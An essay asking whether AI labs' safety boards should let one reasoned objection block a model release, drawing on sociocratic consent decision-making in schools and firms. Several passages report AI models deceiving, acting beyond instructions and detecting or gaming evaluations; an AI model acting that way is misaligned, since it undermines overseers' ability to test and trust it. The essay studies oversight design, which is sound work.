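# Should one reasoned safety objection block the release of an AI model? Consent decision-making from sociocratic schools applied to AI labs

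## The proposal and the argument for it

Under consent decision-making, a group adopts a proposal when no member has a reasoned objection to it, even if nobody is keen on it. The rule is part of sociocracy, a method of running organisations with roots in a Dutch school of the 1920s. Housing communities and cooperatives use it for matters such as budgets, gardens and shared meals. Each time a company finishes an advanced AI model, it faces a weightier decision about whether the model is safe enough to release. The question is whether the people who review a model's risks should use the same rule, so that one reasoned objection stops the release.

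### What a lab decides when it releases a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about virology. That breadth makes a release hard to judge, because the developer has to consider uses that nobody planned. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

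Before releasing a model, labs test its capabilities, meaning what it could do on its own or help someone else do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed labs' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one kind of test, in which novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to the model, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate. Labs also run alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Testers look for deception, for instance, or for actions beyond what the user asked for.

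Tests often don't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. A model that completes a dangerous task has the capability, but a model that fails may have it too if the testers didn't draw it out. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Testers may therefore conclude only that they cannot rule the capability out. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models could help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

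Labs try to decide in advance how to respond to such results by publishing safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and METR counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. The framework of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development. Nine of the twelve companies also state conditions under which they would halt a deployment.

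The release gate is the step at which a lab decides whether it may deploy a model, and on what conditions. Ziosi and colleagues list the usual stages of risk management as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The gate belongs to evaluation, when analysts have estimated the risk and somebody must decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the lab can add safeguards and return to the gate.

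On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company stopped only this release and kept the underlying base model for use in later versions.

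A safety board here means any body that reviews a model's risks before release, whether it advises or decides. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results for the models o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither reached the High level in any category the company tracks.

### The proposal and its rivals

The proposal is that a safety board may release a model only if no member has a reasoned objection.

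A reasoned objection is one backed by an argument that the proposal would harm the group's stated aim. Older sociocratic texts also require it to be "paramount", meaning weighty enough to stop the decision. Dislike does not qualify, and neither does a preference for some other plan. Sociocracy For All's *The Difference Between Whole-Group Consensus and Dynamic Governance/Sociocracy*, a guide from an organisation that teaches the method, has a homely illustration in which a community considers painting its basement. With seven neighbours, the same basement serves to tell consent from the rules that people confuse with it:

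- Under majority vote, a proposal passes when more than half of the voters favour it. Four neighbours vote for paint, three vote against, and the painting goes ahead.
- Under a supermajority rule, it passes only with some larger share, often two-thirds. Four votes out of seven no longer suffice, but five do.
- Under consensus, every member must agree. Six want the paint, the seventh thinks the walls are fine, and the walls stay as they are.
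- With an unexplained veto, one member can stop the proposal and owes nobody a reason. "I don't like it" is enough.
- Under consent, it passes when no member has a reasoned objection. A neighbour who thinks the walls are fine, but sees no harm in painting them, lets the work go ahead. A neighbour who shows that the paint would break the budget stops it.

In practice, many groups that work by consensus let a doubtful member stand aside, which means neither agreeing nor blocking, and some apply consensus in a way that amounts to consent. Sociocracy For All explains that consent does not allow standing aside and that a member must either consent or object, because the group ought to hear whatever makes someone hesitate.

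According to *Many Voices, One Song*, a sociocracy manual by Ted Rau and Jerry Koch-Gonzalez, the rule gives individuals less power than unanimity would, but it gives a majority no power over a minority. Belshaw quotes this passage in *3 advantages of consent-based decision making*. Another extract from the manual, in Belshaw's *Giving consent*, adds that a group may adopt any procedure by consent, including voting or even a dictator, but it cannot ignore reasoned objections.

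### One objection on a board of seven

Suppose a lab's seven-member safety board is reviewing a new model. Six members would release it. The seventh says that the tests cannot rule out a dangerous level of cyber capability. All seven have read the same results, and none claims to know that the model has this capability. They disagree about whether the remaining doubt should delay the release.

| Rule | What a release needs | What happens to the model |
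|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 of 7 in favour | The board releases it, 6 to 1 |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 5 of 7 in favour | The board releases it, 6 to 1 |
| Consensus | All 7 agree | It stays back, unless the seventh member stands aside |
| Unexplained veto | No member uses the veto | It stays back if the seventh member says no, with or without a reason |
| Consent | No reasoned objection | It stays back if the objection is reasoned; otherwise the board releases it |

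Requiring a supermajority would not change the outcome. Three-quarters of seven is 5.25, so a three-quarters rule needs six votes, and the release has six. Under any rule that only counts votes and doesn't require all seven, the lone objector loses unless the discussion changes somebody's mind, because the quality of the argument has no formal weight in the vote.

Under consent, the quality of the argument decides the outcome. A reasoned objection blocks the release until the objector withdraws it or the board resolves it. To resolve it, the members look for a change to the proposal that would remove the problem, a step that sociocratic groups call integration. This board might at first give the model only to vetted security teams, or order a longer series of tests with better tools. If the objection no longer holds against the new version, the release goes through.

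Consent can approve a release that a majority vote would reject, so it is not simply a stricter vote. Suppose that three members favour a release and the other four would rather wait for the next model, though none of the four can name any harm. The release would lose a vote by four to three but pass under consent, because a preference for waiting is not an objection. Sociocratic groups summarise the standard as "good enough for now, safe enough to try".

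The seventh member's worry has a real counterpart. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a statement of 7 August, OpenAI said that after internal tests and expert assessments it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, and promised tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Here the company itself reached the finding, whereas in the invented case one member stands against six. In both cases, "cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and someone still has to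 decide what to do about it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for letting the seventh member stop the release can be reconstructed as an argument with four premises. The argument combines sociocratic ideas about objections with what labs and researchers have written about the risks of release.

1. A board can tell reasoned objections from others without holding a vote on them.
2. Releasing a dangerous model is so much worse than delaying an acceptable one that extra false alarms are worth bearing.
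3. Members know enough, and are free enough, to object when they should.
4. Holding back one lab's release lowers the danger.

Therefore, a safety board should release a model only if no member has a reasoned objection.

Premise 1 is that a board has a workable way to decide whether an objection counts without putting it to a vote or relying on the objector's word alone. For example, the board could use a written aim and a shared test of what would harm that aim. In the basement example, an objection about an overspent budget passes such a test, and a dislike of the colour fails it. Without this premise, there is no separate rule to defend. If the other six members vote on whether the seventh's objection counts, they can vote it down, and the board has majority rule with an extra step. If every objection counts on the objector's word alone, each member has a veto, and the demand for reasons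 is a formality.

Premise 2 concerns two kinds of error: releasing a dangerous model (a miss) and holding back an acceptable one (a false alarm). A board that gives way to a lone objector will avoid some misses that a majority would have made, but it will also cause more false alarms, because lone objectors are sometimes wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, holding the model back is the better choice once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the two errors are equally harmful, that chance has to exceed 50%.

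False alarms do cause harm. OpenAI said in its August statement that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and defenders cannot use a model the lab has not released. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider form of the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Premise 2 supports acting early for the single decision at the release gate.

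Premise 3 is about the people on the board. A consent rule works only as well as the objections that members raise. Members need access to the test results, enough expertise to see what is missing from them, and the ability to speak up without ruining their careers. The pressure on them can be considerable. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points to the financial rewards for having the best model on the market, and notes that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its developer event, while users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Under the rule, a member who stays silent because of such pressure has consented. If six of seven members favor release, the seventh member's silence doesn't change the result of a majority vote, but under consent it may remove the only objection blocking the release.

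The argument needs premise 4 because a block might do no good even if the first three premises are true. Other labs keep building and releasing models while one lab waits. Anthropic gave this as a reason when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company's reasoning that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a lab slowing down alone may hand the lead to less responsible ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and METR's index *Published company policies* lists a version 3.4.

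Premise 4 requires that the total danger be lower if the lab holds the model back than if it releases it, counting what rivals release in the meantime and what the lab loses by waiting. This can be true even if rivals don't stop. It depends largely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If no other model comes close to the cyber capability that worries the seventh member, a block keeps attackers from getting that capability for as long as the block lasts. But attackers can use a competitor's model instead if one with the same capability and weaker safeguards is already on sale.

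## How consent decision-making works in sociocratic schools

In 1926, Kees Boeke, a Dutch educator and pacifist, and his wife Betty Cadbury, an English Quaker, started a school for their eight children in Bilthoven, in the Netherlands. They called it the Children's Community Workshop because they wanted pupils to see themselves as workers whose job was to learn. By 1945 the community had grown to 400 pupils, teachers and other staff, according to *First Implementation of Sociocracy*, a short history on sociocracy.info. Pupils and adults decided how to run the school in regular meetings, without voting.

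### Boeke's case against majority rule

The couple borrowed their procedure from the Quakers, a religious movement that had long managed its affairs without majority votes. *Sociocracy* (Boeke, 1945) describes one of the Quakers' business meetings, which opens in silence. A Clerk reads out each subject, and anyone present, of any age, may speak about it. When the Clerk thinks the time is right, he reads aloud a draft minute of what the group seems to think. If he feels the need, everyone falls silent for a while, and Boeke says this silence often leads to a solution everyone can accept.

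The school's version was a weekly meeting called the Talkover. The children objected at first and asked Boeke to make the decisions for them, but he insisted on the meeting. When the school outgrew a single meeting, he suggested a meeting of representatives. The children disliked that idea too, but this time he waited, and six months later they proposed it themselves.

Boeke had an early draft of his essay in his pocket when the Germans arrested him for hiding Jews during the occupation. He accepted that it is better to count heads than to break them. But a majority overrules every independent view, he argued, and the losing minority then makes government inefficient by opposing it at every turn. A dictator can also win an enormous majority by intimidation. In place of majority rule he proposed three rules:

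1. The group considers the interests of all its members, and each member bows to the interests of the whole.
2. The group acts only on solutions that everyone can accept.
3. Once the members have decided unanimously, all of them act on the decision.

This is consensus, since every member has to agree. Boeke thought it would work only if members trusted each other and treated other people's interests as no less real and important than their own. He recommended groups of about forty for discussing general aims and three to six for detailed decisions. Each group also needed a leader who had learnt the technique, and he thought this kind of government was unthinkable unless schools taught it to the young.

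### What Endenburg changed

Gerard Endenburg attended the school during the Second World War, became an electrical engineer and took over his family's engineering company in 1968. Two years later he cut it from 160 employees to 100 so he could test a new way of running a business there. He wanted the harmony he remembered from school, but the Boekes' method had depended on a homogeneous group whose members cared about one another, according to sociocracy.info's *Gerard Endenburg*. A company hires people to do particular jobs, and many of them hardly know each other. When it is under pressure, it can't wait for them to develop such feelings.

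Endenburg's solution was to replace consensus with consent. According to the summary of his dissertation in Minnaar's *Highly Egalitarian Organizations* (2023), a consensus meeting asks members for a "yes", which relies on solidarity, whereas a consent meeting lets them give a reasoned "no". *History and Philosophy* on sociocracy.info explains that in Endenburg's method, members base their objections on whether they could still work towards the aim if the proposal went ahead.

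An electrician can therefore consent to a rota he dislikes, written by a colleague he has never spoken to, as long as he can still do his job under it. He doesn't have to rely on the colleague's goodwill, because he can block a rota that would make his work impossible. This makes the rule better suited than Boeke's to people who do not yet trust one another.

Endenburg also limited consent to setting policy and choosing people to fill roles. Managers in his circles make everyday decisions within the agreed policies. A model release isn't clearly a policy decision or an everyday one. A sociocratic lab might well use consent to adopt its safety framework and then let one person apply it to each model. The proposal for safety boards goes further by requiring consent to each release, which makes more sense if the framework leaves the hardest judgements open.

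Some people within the movement doubt that Endenburg changed the rule much. An essay on sociocracy.info argues that comparisons usually set the best understanding of consent against the worst understanding of consensus. It says the larger difference is in the structure around the decision, with small circles, delegated work and policies that the group evaluates. If that is right, a safety board that copied only the objection rule would lack much of what makes the rule work.

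The company still uses the method. Managing director Rik Kant told European Business that its roughly 130 employees decide by consent, and that a decision stands when nobody present has "substantiated and overriding objections".

### A consent meeting, step by step

*Many Voices One Song* (Rau and Koch-Gonzalez, 2018) gives the fullest account of the procedure. A circle usually has six to eight members, who take turns speaking in rounds. A facilitator runs the meeting.

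1. Someone presents a proposal, preferably in writing, and reads it aloud.
2. Members ask clarifying questions. They say what they need to know to understand the proposal and keep their opinions for later.
3. Each member gives a quick reaction, in five sentences or fewer. A member who plans to object can say so here. The facilitator may accept small improvements at this point.
4. The facilitator restates the proposal and asks each member in turn, "Do you have any objection?" Every member either consents or objects, and the round goes on to the end even if the first person objects.
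5. If there is an objection, the circle tries to integrate it. Members ask the objector what might go wrong and how they would know, and the whole circle works out what this has to do with its aim. Then they collect ideas for changing the proposal.
6. The facilitator puts the amended proposal to a new consent round.

Rau and Koch-Gonzalez prefer to ask about objections, as in step 4, because a worried member can then answer "yes", which is easier than refusing consent. They also tell facilitators to follow up when someone consents but sounds hesitant.

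Minnaar reports that absent members consent automatically in Endenburg's design. Rau and Koch-Gonzalez say that most groups they know assume absent members consent when a decision is no surprise. They also suggest giving an absent member 24 hours after receiving the minutes to object, or putting the decision on hold until the member consents.

Sociocracy For All's *Robert's Rules and Sociocracy* includes an example from a school leader who uses the method. Students were planning an end-of-year party, and the younger ones proposed renting a bounce house. The older ones objected that it would be unsafe because there were too many students to fit inside. This is a reasoned objection if the aim is a party that the whole school can enjoy safely. It also rests on a fact that anyone can check, the number of children the bounce house holds.

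To integrate the objection, the students had to find a plan that kept the bouncing and removed the crowding. They chose a field trip to a local trampoline park, where everyone could jump with more room. The younger students gave up their original plan but still got much of what they had wanted.

The older students did not need a majority to bring this about. The writer argues that under majority rule, the two sides would have fought over whether to have a bounce house, and one side would have lost. That is a little unfair to voting, since people who vote can also amend a motion, as the writer acknowledges. But a side that already has enough votes to win has less reason to look for an amendment.

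### Trying a decision and reviewing it

The slogan "good enough for now, safe enough to try" means that members shouldn't keep polishing a proposal until everybody loves it, but the group should go ahead only when the step seems safe. These two aims are compatible because sociocratic groups set a term for each policy and review it when the term ends.

One standard way to meet an objection is to shorten the proposal's term. Members ask whether it would be safe to try for three months, for example, rather than whether to drop it. Another is to measure whether the feared effect occurs. In an example from Rau and Koch-Gonzalez, a non-profit wants to save money by sending its newsletter less often, and one member fears that website visits and donations will fall. The circle tries the change for six months and checks both figures every week. It agrees to consider abandoning the trial if visits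 fall by 15% or donations by 10%. In the end, visits fall by 7% and donations by 4%.

The worried member was right to expect a loss, but the circle learned that it was small. The circle could risk trying the change because it could go back to a monthly newsletter at any time. Review dates offer much less protection when a decision is hard to undo. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, cannot take them back after three months.

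A member who has second thoughts before the review date cannot suspend the policy alone. It stays in force until the circle decides otherwise, and members decide by consent whether to bring the review forward. On a safety board with the same rule, one member could block a release but could not withdraw the model a month later by changing her mind.

### When a decision concerns several circles

Larger organisations connect their circles through double links. At least two people from each circle, its leader and an elected representative, sit as full members of the next circle up. The leader brings decisions down, and the representative takes the circle's concerns up without going through the leader.

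In *The Creative Forces of Self-Organization*, Buck and Endenburg describe an electrical company that lost the shipyard that provided nearly all of its boat department's work. The board decided to lay off most of the department. Max, an electrician in another department, thought the threatened workers should look for new customers instead. His circle consented and made him an extra representative to the company's general circle, which then sent him to the board. After a heated debate, the board agreed to a slightly modified plan, and within three weeks the company had enough new orders to make the layoffs unnecessary.

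The story is based on a real event, though the people telling it are the method's inventor and a consultant who teaches it. It illustrates how someone low in a hierarchy can reopen a decision at the top. Max did not have to persuade his manager to pass the idea on.

### When no agreement comes

Boeke wrote that if a group finds no solution everyone accepts, the present situation usually has to continue for the time being. In his experience, this encouraged progress, contrary to what he knew critics would expect, because people search harder for a solution when they know they must agree.

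Rau and Koch-Gonzalez recommend that circles plan how to get more information or set a date to return to the subject, rather than just wait. A circle may also agree by consent to take a vote or to let one person decide. None of these steps is guaranteed to settle the matter, since a member who objects to the proposal may also object to putting it to a vote.

A deadlock therefore leaves the existing arrangement in place, so it matters who has to make the proposal. At a release gate, the proposal is to release the model, so a deadlock prevents the release. But if a lab had already set a launch date and a worried member had to propose a delay, one colleague with a reasoned objection to the delay could keep the launch on schedule. A lab that adopted the rule would need to state in writing that every release requires fresh consent.

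### Schools that vote

Democratic schools let everyone in the school community help run the school and let pupils direct their own learning. Most of them decide by majority vote, some seek consensus and only a small number use sociocracy, according to *Sociocracy in Schools* (Osorio and Shread, 2021). Summerhill, a school in Suffolk, England, that dates from 1921, and the Sudbury schools decide by vote. At the original Sudbury school, Sudbury Valley in Massachusetts, a School Meeting manages everything, including hiring staff.

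The case for voting is strongest in a meeting like that. A school has to know who will teach next year, and a vote gives an answer even when people still disagree. Rau and Koch-Gonzalez, who prefer consent, grant that majority voting is fast and suits very large groups with little information. Where votes are equal, a small child has as much say as a teacher. And no single person can keep a bad rule in place by objecting to every replacement, so a pupil who wants change needs to persuade only a majority.

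Advocates of consent criticize how voting affects the losing side. The school leader from the bounce house story recalls a meeting at a democratic school about whether some comments on a wall were transphobic. The side that considered them a joke narrowly won the vote, and some students left in tears, feeling that nobody had listened to them. More than a year later, at a school that used sociocracy, the school leader watched students calmly discuss profanity and hate speech in rounds. They banned hate speech, allowed profanity in private spaces if those present agreed, and set a date to check whether the policy was working.

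The schools and students were different, and the second meeting was making a general policy rather than judging something a classmate might have written. The rounds may also have calmed the discussion more than the decision rule did, and a school that votes could use rounds too.

### What the studies found

*Does Sociocracy Support Student Voice?* (Wilder, 2022) is the most detailed study of a sociocratic student body. It looks at New Roots Charter School, a public school in Ithaca, New York, with 137 students, where the student council has used consent since 2016. Wilder interviewed 10 council members aged 14 to 17 for half an hour each, held a group discussion with 12 ninth-graders and recorded two council meetings.

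Nine of the 10 council members spoke positively about sociocracy, and nine said serving on the council had helped them grow, especially in how they communicate. Six students gave examples of student-led changes. One council member pointed out at a meeting that the school wasn't changing its air filters often enough, and a week later the filters were running all the time and staff were changing them. The council asked the whole school to consent to a policy on COVID-19 masks, and every student signed.

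Some answers were less favourable. Two students said consent was slower than majority voting and agreement was hard to reach. Five of the ninth-graders declined to answer questions about the council or said they knew little about it. Four students said sociocracy had not spread widely through the school.

The study has no comparison school and no measurements from before 2016. Wilder conducted and analysed the interviews herself, and she works for Sociocracy For All, which teaches the method. She found the administration receptive, and the effect of that receptiveness is hard to separate from the effect of consent. One student got an unpopular class cancelled with a letter and a petition, without using the council's procedure. Wilder limits her conclusion to schools whose administrations are ready to act on what students say.

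Wilder also summarises a 2020 study by Owen and Buck that has a comparison group. Students at Rainbow Community School scored higher than 25,000 peers who had previously taken the same test of reflective judgement and of seeing other people's perspectives. The school used sociocracy mainly among its staff, with similar processes for students. Owen and Buck acknowledge that they have not proved sociocracy caused the higher scores. The teaching, or differences in the families who choose such schools, could also explain them.

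For firms, the best evidence is Buck's 1999 master's thesis on several sociocratic organisations in the Netherlands. Buck and Endenburg report that it found staff at these organisations to be significantly more committed to their employers than typical Dutch workers. This statistical comparison is stronger evidence than a set of interviews, but committed people may also seek out such employers. Buck and Endenburg also mention productivity gains of up to 30% or 40% in "research studies", but they don't name the studies, so those figures are weak evidence.

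All of this research concerns how people feel about a process or what they learn from it. It offers some evidence that consent helps quieter members speak, which would matter on a safety board. But council members can feel heard and still make a bad decision, and none of the research measures how often a circle let a harmful proposal through or held up a good one.

Even a perfect record of school decisions would be weak evidence about rare disasters. If one decision in a thousand led to serious harm, a council that makes one decision a week, forty weeks a year, would take 25 years on average to make a harmful one. People can also behave differently when a lot of money is at stake, as when an objection would delay a product that investors are waiting for, than when a teenager objects to a bounce house.

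### What a school supplies

Boeke's essay, the manuals and the examples from schools suggest five conditions that help consent decision-making work. A safety board would have to establish these conditions some other way or work without them.

- The members share an aim. Rau and Koch-Gonzalez call this a precondition, and they admit that consent is a poor way to choose a colour, where there may be nothing for an objection to refer to.
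- They keep dealing with one another. The New Roots council meets every week, so a student who objects to everything today will need her classmates' consent next week. Repeated meetings also give members time to learn which colleagues raise worries that turn out to be sound.
- Most decisions are small, and the group can reverse them. If a policy on school lunches fails, the council can change it next term. This lets a doubtful member consent to a trial without accepting the result for good.
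- Information is open. The *Foundations Of Sociocracy Training Reference Manual* asks for direct access to all policy documents and records relating to one's work, and adds "No secrets!" Without such access, members may consent only because they have not seen the problem.
- The members live with the result. Students who agree to a mask policy have to wear the masks, so they have a reason to object to a bad policy and a reason to accept a workable one. When a safety board releases a model, most of the people who bear the risk are outside the room and cannot object.

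## What makes a safety objection reasoned

The students who objected to a bounce house could point to the number of children it holds. The seventh member of the safety board has less evidence for her objection, which is only that the tests cannot rule out a dangerous level of cyber capability. Premise 1 is that the board can decide whether her objection counts without voting on it or just taking her word for it.

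To make a reasoned objection, an objector must name the board's aim, say what harm the release would do to it, and explain how the release would cause that harm. Sociocratic and related groups differ on how strong the argument must be and who decides whether the objector has given one.

### Three standards

Endenburg required an objection to be "argued and paramount". Sharon Villines, who co-wrote a handbook on the method with John Buck, explains these conditions in an appendix to a reprint of Boeke's essay. An objection is paramount if it is serious enough to prevent the member from supporting the group's aims. It is argued if the member explains it clearly enough for the others to understand and resolve it. Thinking as an engineer, Endenburg wanted people to be able to stop when they could not function, as a machine part does.

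The objector doesn't have to prove that harm will follow, but accounts differ on how much support an objection needs. Endenburg's company defines an objection as a "well-founded counter-argument", according to *Objections* (Villines, 2012). An article in the magazine *Communities* says an objection should rest on observable facts and reasonable conclusions from them. Villines is more lenient in a message quoted by Lambert (2009), which allows an objection to start as a bad feeling, as long as the member helps the others clarify it.

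Accounts also differ on who judges an objection. In Permateachers' *What is the Sociocratic Circle-organization Method?*, the objector says whether her objection is paramount. According to the summary of the method printed with Boeke's essay, the members of the circle decide whether an objection meets the criteria.

Rau and Koch-Gonzalez drop the word "paramount". In their manual, a member objects if she has reasons to assume that the proposal would get in the way of the circle's aim. In one example, a co-working space considers letting people reserve projectors in advance. One member objects that people might book equipment and never use it, which would leave less for everyone else. The circle's aim is to provide access to equipment, so the objection is reasoned. The manual doesn't require figures on unused bookings.

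Under this aim-based standard, an objection counts as soon as a member voices it, without anyone ruling on its validity. The circle then explores how it bears on the aim. Rau and Koch-Gonzalez also reject a weaker category of "concerns", because a member who raises only a concern leaves the others to decide whether to deal with it. Sociocracy 3.0, another version of the method, keeps that category. Its *Objections* defines a concern as an assumption without enough reasoning or evidence to qualify as an objection in the eyes of those considering it. A concern does not stop a proposal, so the listeners have a good deal of power over what can block one.

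The most detailed criteria are in HolacracyOne's *Holacracy Constitution*, the rulebook of a management system in which circles also adopt a proposal once nobody objects. In version 5.0, a concern counts as an objection only if the objector can give a reasonable argument that it meets all four of these criteria:

1. The proposal would make the circle less able to pursue its purpose or carry out its continuing duties.
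2. It would limit the objector's ability to do the same in a role that he or she represents in the circle.
3. The concern does not already exist without the proposal.
4. The proposal would necessarily cause the harm, or it might cause it and the circle would not have an adequate chance to adapt before significant harm could result.

A concern also counts, regardless of the four criteria, if the proposal would break the Constitution. The facilitator tests objections but may judge only whether the objector has given a logical argument for each criterion, not whether the argument is accurate or the problem matters much. So here too the objector has to give reasons but does not have to prove harm.

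Holacracy applies this test to roles, policies and elections, so a lab that used it for model releases would be extending it to a new kind of decision. The second criterion would be a problem because a member whose role covers biological risk could not object to a cyber risk unless the lab made every member responsible for the safety of the whole release.

### The regress problem

Suppose the seventh member objects and a colleague replies that her objection isn't reasoned. Voting on whether it is reasoned would bring back majority rule, and taking her word would give her a veto. Deciding by consent doesn't help either, because she can object to the dismissal, and the board must then decide whether her new objection is reasoned.

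Sociocracy 3.0's *Test Arguments Qualify as Objections* turns this regress into a procedure. The facilitator asks whether anyone disagrees that the argument qualifies as an objection, then whether anyone disagrees with that disagreement, and continues until the group reaches an argument that nobody disputes. Members also list each argument's premises and check them one at a time. This is a good way to clear up misunderstandings, but a divided group may never reach an undisputed argument.

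In March 2007, Villines told a mailing list for cohousing communities that the group decides whether an objection is valid, in a consent round that leaves out the objector. Eight days later, in *Re: Objections in Consensus*, Villines (2007) corrected this, writing that only the objector can decide whether an objection is paramount, and that the group may go ahead only if the objector will not argue the case or help to resolve it.

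Her first version would let the six dismiss the seventh if all six consented. Her correction protects the seventh member but also lets anyone who keeps talking hold out indefinitely. Gould (2007), a Quaker writing in the same discussion, gave a reason to worry about dismissal. Quaker meetings at first rejected some members' objections to Quakers owning slaves, and accepted them only after those members had persisted, sometimes for years.

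Some communities try a compromise in which a few other members must see a legitimate link between the objection and a shared goal. Villines (2008), in *Re: Consensus decision making*, replied that this has the same effect as a majority vote. The effect isn't quite the same, because if the board required one other member to see the link, two of the seven could hold up a release. The second member would only have to agree that the worry was relevant, not share it. But an objector whom nobody else understands would still lose, and the proposal is meant to protect lone objectors.

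Villines also criticizes the word "paramount", which she says is "in the eye of the beholder". In Sociocratic Democracy's *Consensus, Consent, and Objections*, she argues that anyone who refuses consent thinks their objection is paramount. In Sociocratic Democracy's *Objections*, she adds that arguing about the word shifts attention from the proposal to the objector's motives and character, while nobody examines why the others consent. A safety board could correct some of that imbalance by asking the six who consent to explain why they think the tests are good enough.

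Even if the word is dropped, someone still has to judge objections. In Holacracy, a facilitator does this by checking only the form of the argument. Cowan writes in *A Better Way to Test Objections in Holacracy* that the facilitator judges whether an objection is "reasoned, not reasonable". He compares this to asking someone for a verb that describes what they did yesterday. The facilitator can reject "cat" because it is a noun, but has to accept "time-traveling", however implausible.

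This stops the six from outvoting the seventh, and it stops the facilitator from dismissing her just because he is unconvinced. It also lets a bad argument through if the objector knows what form it must take. Cowan accepts "this accountability will inconvenience me ever so slightly" as a statement of harm, though it may fail on other grounds. Conversely, a sound worry may be rejected if a member expresses it badly, since the facilitator can test only what she says.

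The limits on the facilitator can also be lifted in a deadlock. If a proposal remains unresolved after reasonable time and effort, the facilitator may declare a breakdown. HolacracyOne then allows the facilitator to judge the logic and relevance of the arguments, and the facilitator of the next circle up may take over the role. At a lab, this could let someone close to management rule on an objection when only one member is holding out.

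*Objections as Gifts* (Leilani, 2024) gives the facilitator the power from the start to rule on whether an objection is valid. The facilitator hears the circle's comments first, and the objector cannot create a deadlock by objecting to the ruling. That works, but when one member of a seven-person board objects to a release, the facilitator may be one of the six who want it.

Leilani also advises groups to agree in writing beforehand on how they will judge objections. If a board publishes its criteria before it sees a model, members can't shape them to get the result they want. A lab's safety framework already does part of this when it defines a capability level and the safeguards for it. Publishing the criteria leaves less to argue about, but members may still disagree about whether a particular result meets them, so someone still has to judge.

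An outside judge can end the regress by giving a final ruling. At W3C, the consortium that develops web standards, staff first try to resolve a formal objection, and if they fail, they prepare a report for a council that decides. Villines's own solution is similar. A circle that cannot agree refers the matter upwards, eventually to a top circle that includes outside experts. Rau and Koch-Gonzalez object that members are no longer equals once they need a judge. Losing that equality matters a great deal in a cooperative but less on a safety board, whose purpose is to catch dangerous models. The judge still has to be independent of the managers who want to launch.

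Premise 1 therefore holds only in a limited form. A board with written criteria and a facilitator who checks the form of objections can identify, without a vote, which ones come with relevant reasons. To tell strong reasons from weak ones, it needs an outside judge or an objector who is willing to change her mind.

### Five objections to one release

Suppose the board's written aim is to release useful models without causing severe harm, and the lab plans to offer this model through its own servers. The table applies the three standards to five objections that the seventh member might raise. It follows Villines's corrected reading of "paramount", under which the objector decides.

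| Objection | Argued and paramount | Aim-based | Holacracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result is above the threshold, and the required safeguards are missing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "We cannot rule it out" | Passes if she explains the doubt and calls it paramount | Passes if she has a reason to suspect this model | Passes if serious harm could come before the lab can react |
| Testing time was too short | Passes if she explains what the tests may have missed | Passes if she links the gap to severe harm | Fails until she names a harm, then as in the row above |
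| The model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested | Passes if she explains why this undermines the results | Passes if she has evidence about this model | Passes if she has such evidence and harm could come too fast |
| AI progress as a whole is too fast | Can pass | Fails | Fails |

The result above the threshold is the easiest case because anyone on the board can check the facts: the framework requires certain safeguards at this level, the model has reached it, and the safeguards aren't ready. If they were ready, the same result would not be an objection by itself. A lab could give its framework the status that the Constitution has in Holacracy, so that any release that breached it would be blocked automatically.

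"We cannot rule it out" is too general on its own, because no set of tests rules out every danger and the same objection would block every model. The seventh member has to explain why these tests leave a serious doubt about this model. She might point out that it completed all but the last step of a simulated attack before running out of time, which is a reason to suspect that it could finish with a little more. Under Holacracy she must also argue that attackers could do significant harm before the lab noticed and responded.

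The complaint about testing time identifies a fault in the process but not yet a harm. Holacracy's *Governance Card* (2023), a prompt sheet for meetings, includes a question for this situation: is the objection a reason the proposal causes harm, or is the proposal merely unneeded or incomplete? The seventh member could answer that the lab's last model showed its most dangerous skill only in the third week of testing, and that testers have had this one for five days. The board could then integrate her objection fairly easily by giving the testers more time.

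More time would help much less with the fourth objection. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Stated that generally, the objection also applies to other models and would remain true if the lab dropped the release, so Holacracy's third criterion excludes it. The objection passes if the seventh member has evidence about this model, such as transcripts in which it mentions being tested, or scores that change when testers disguise the test.

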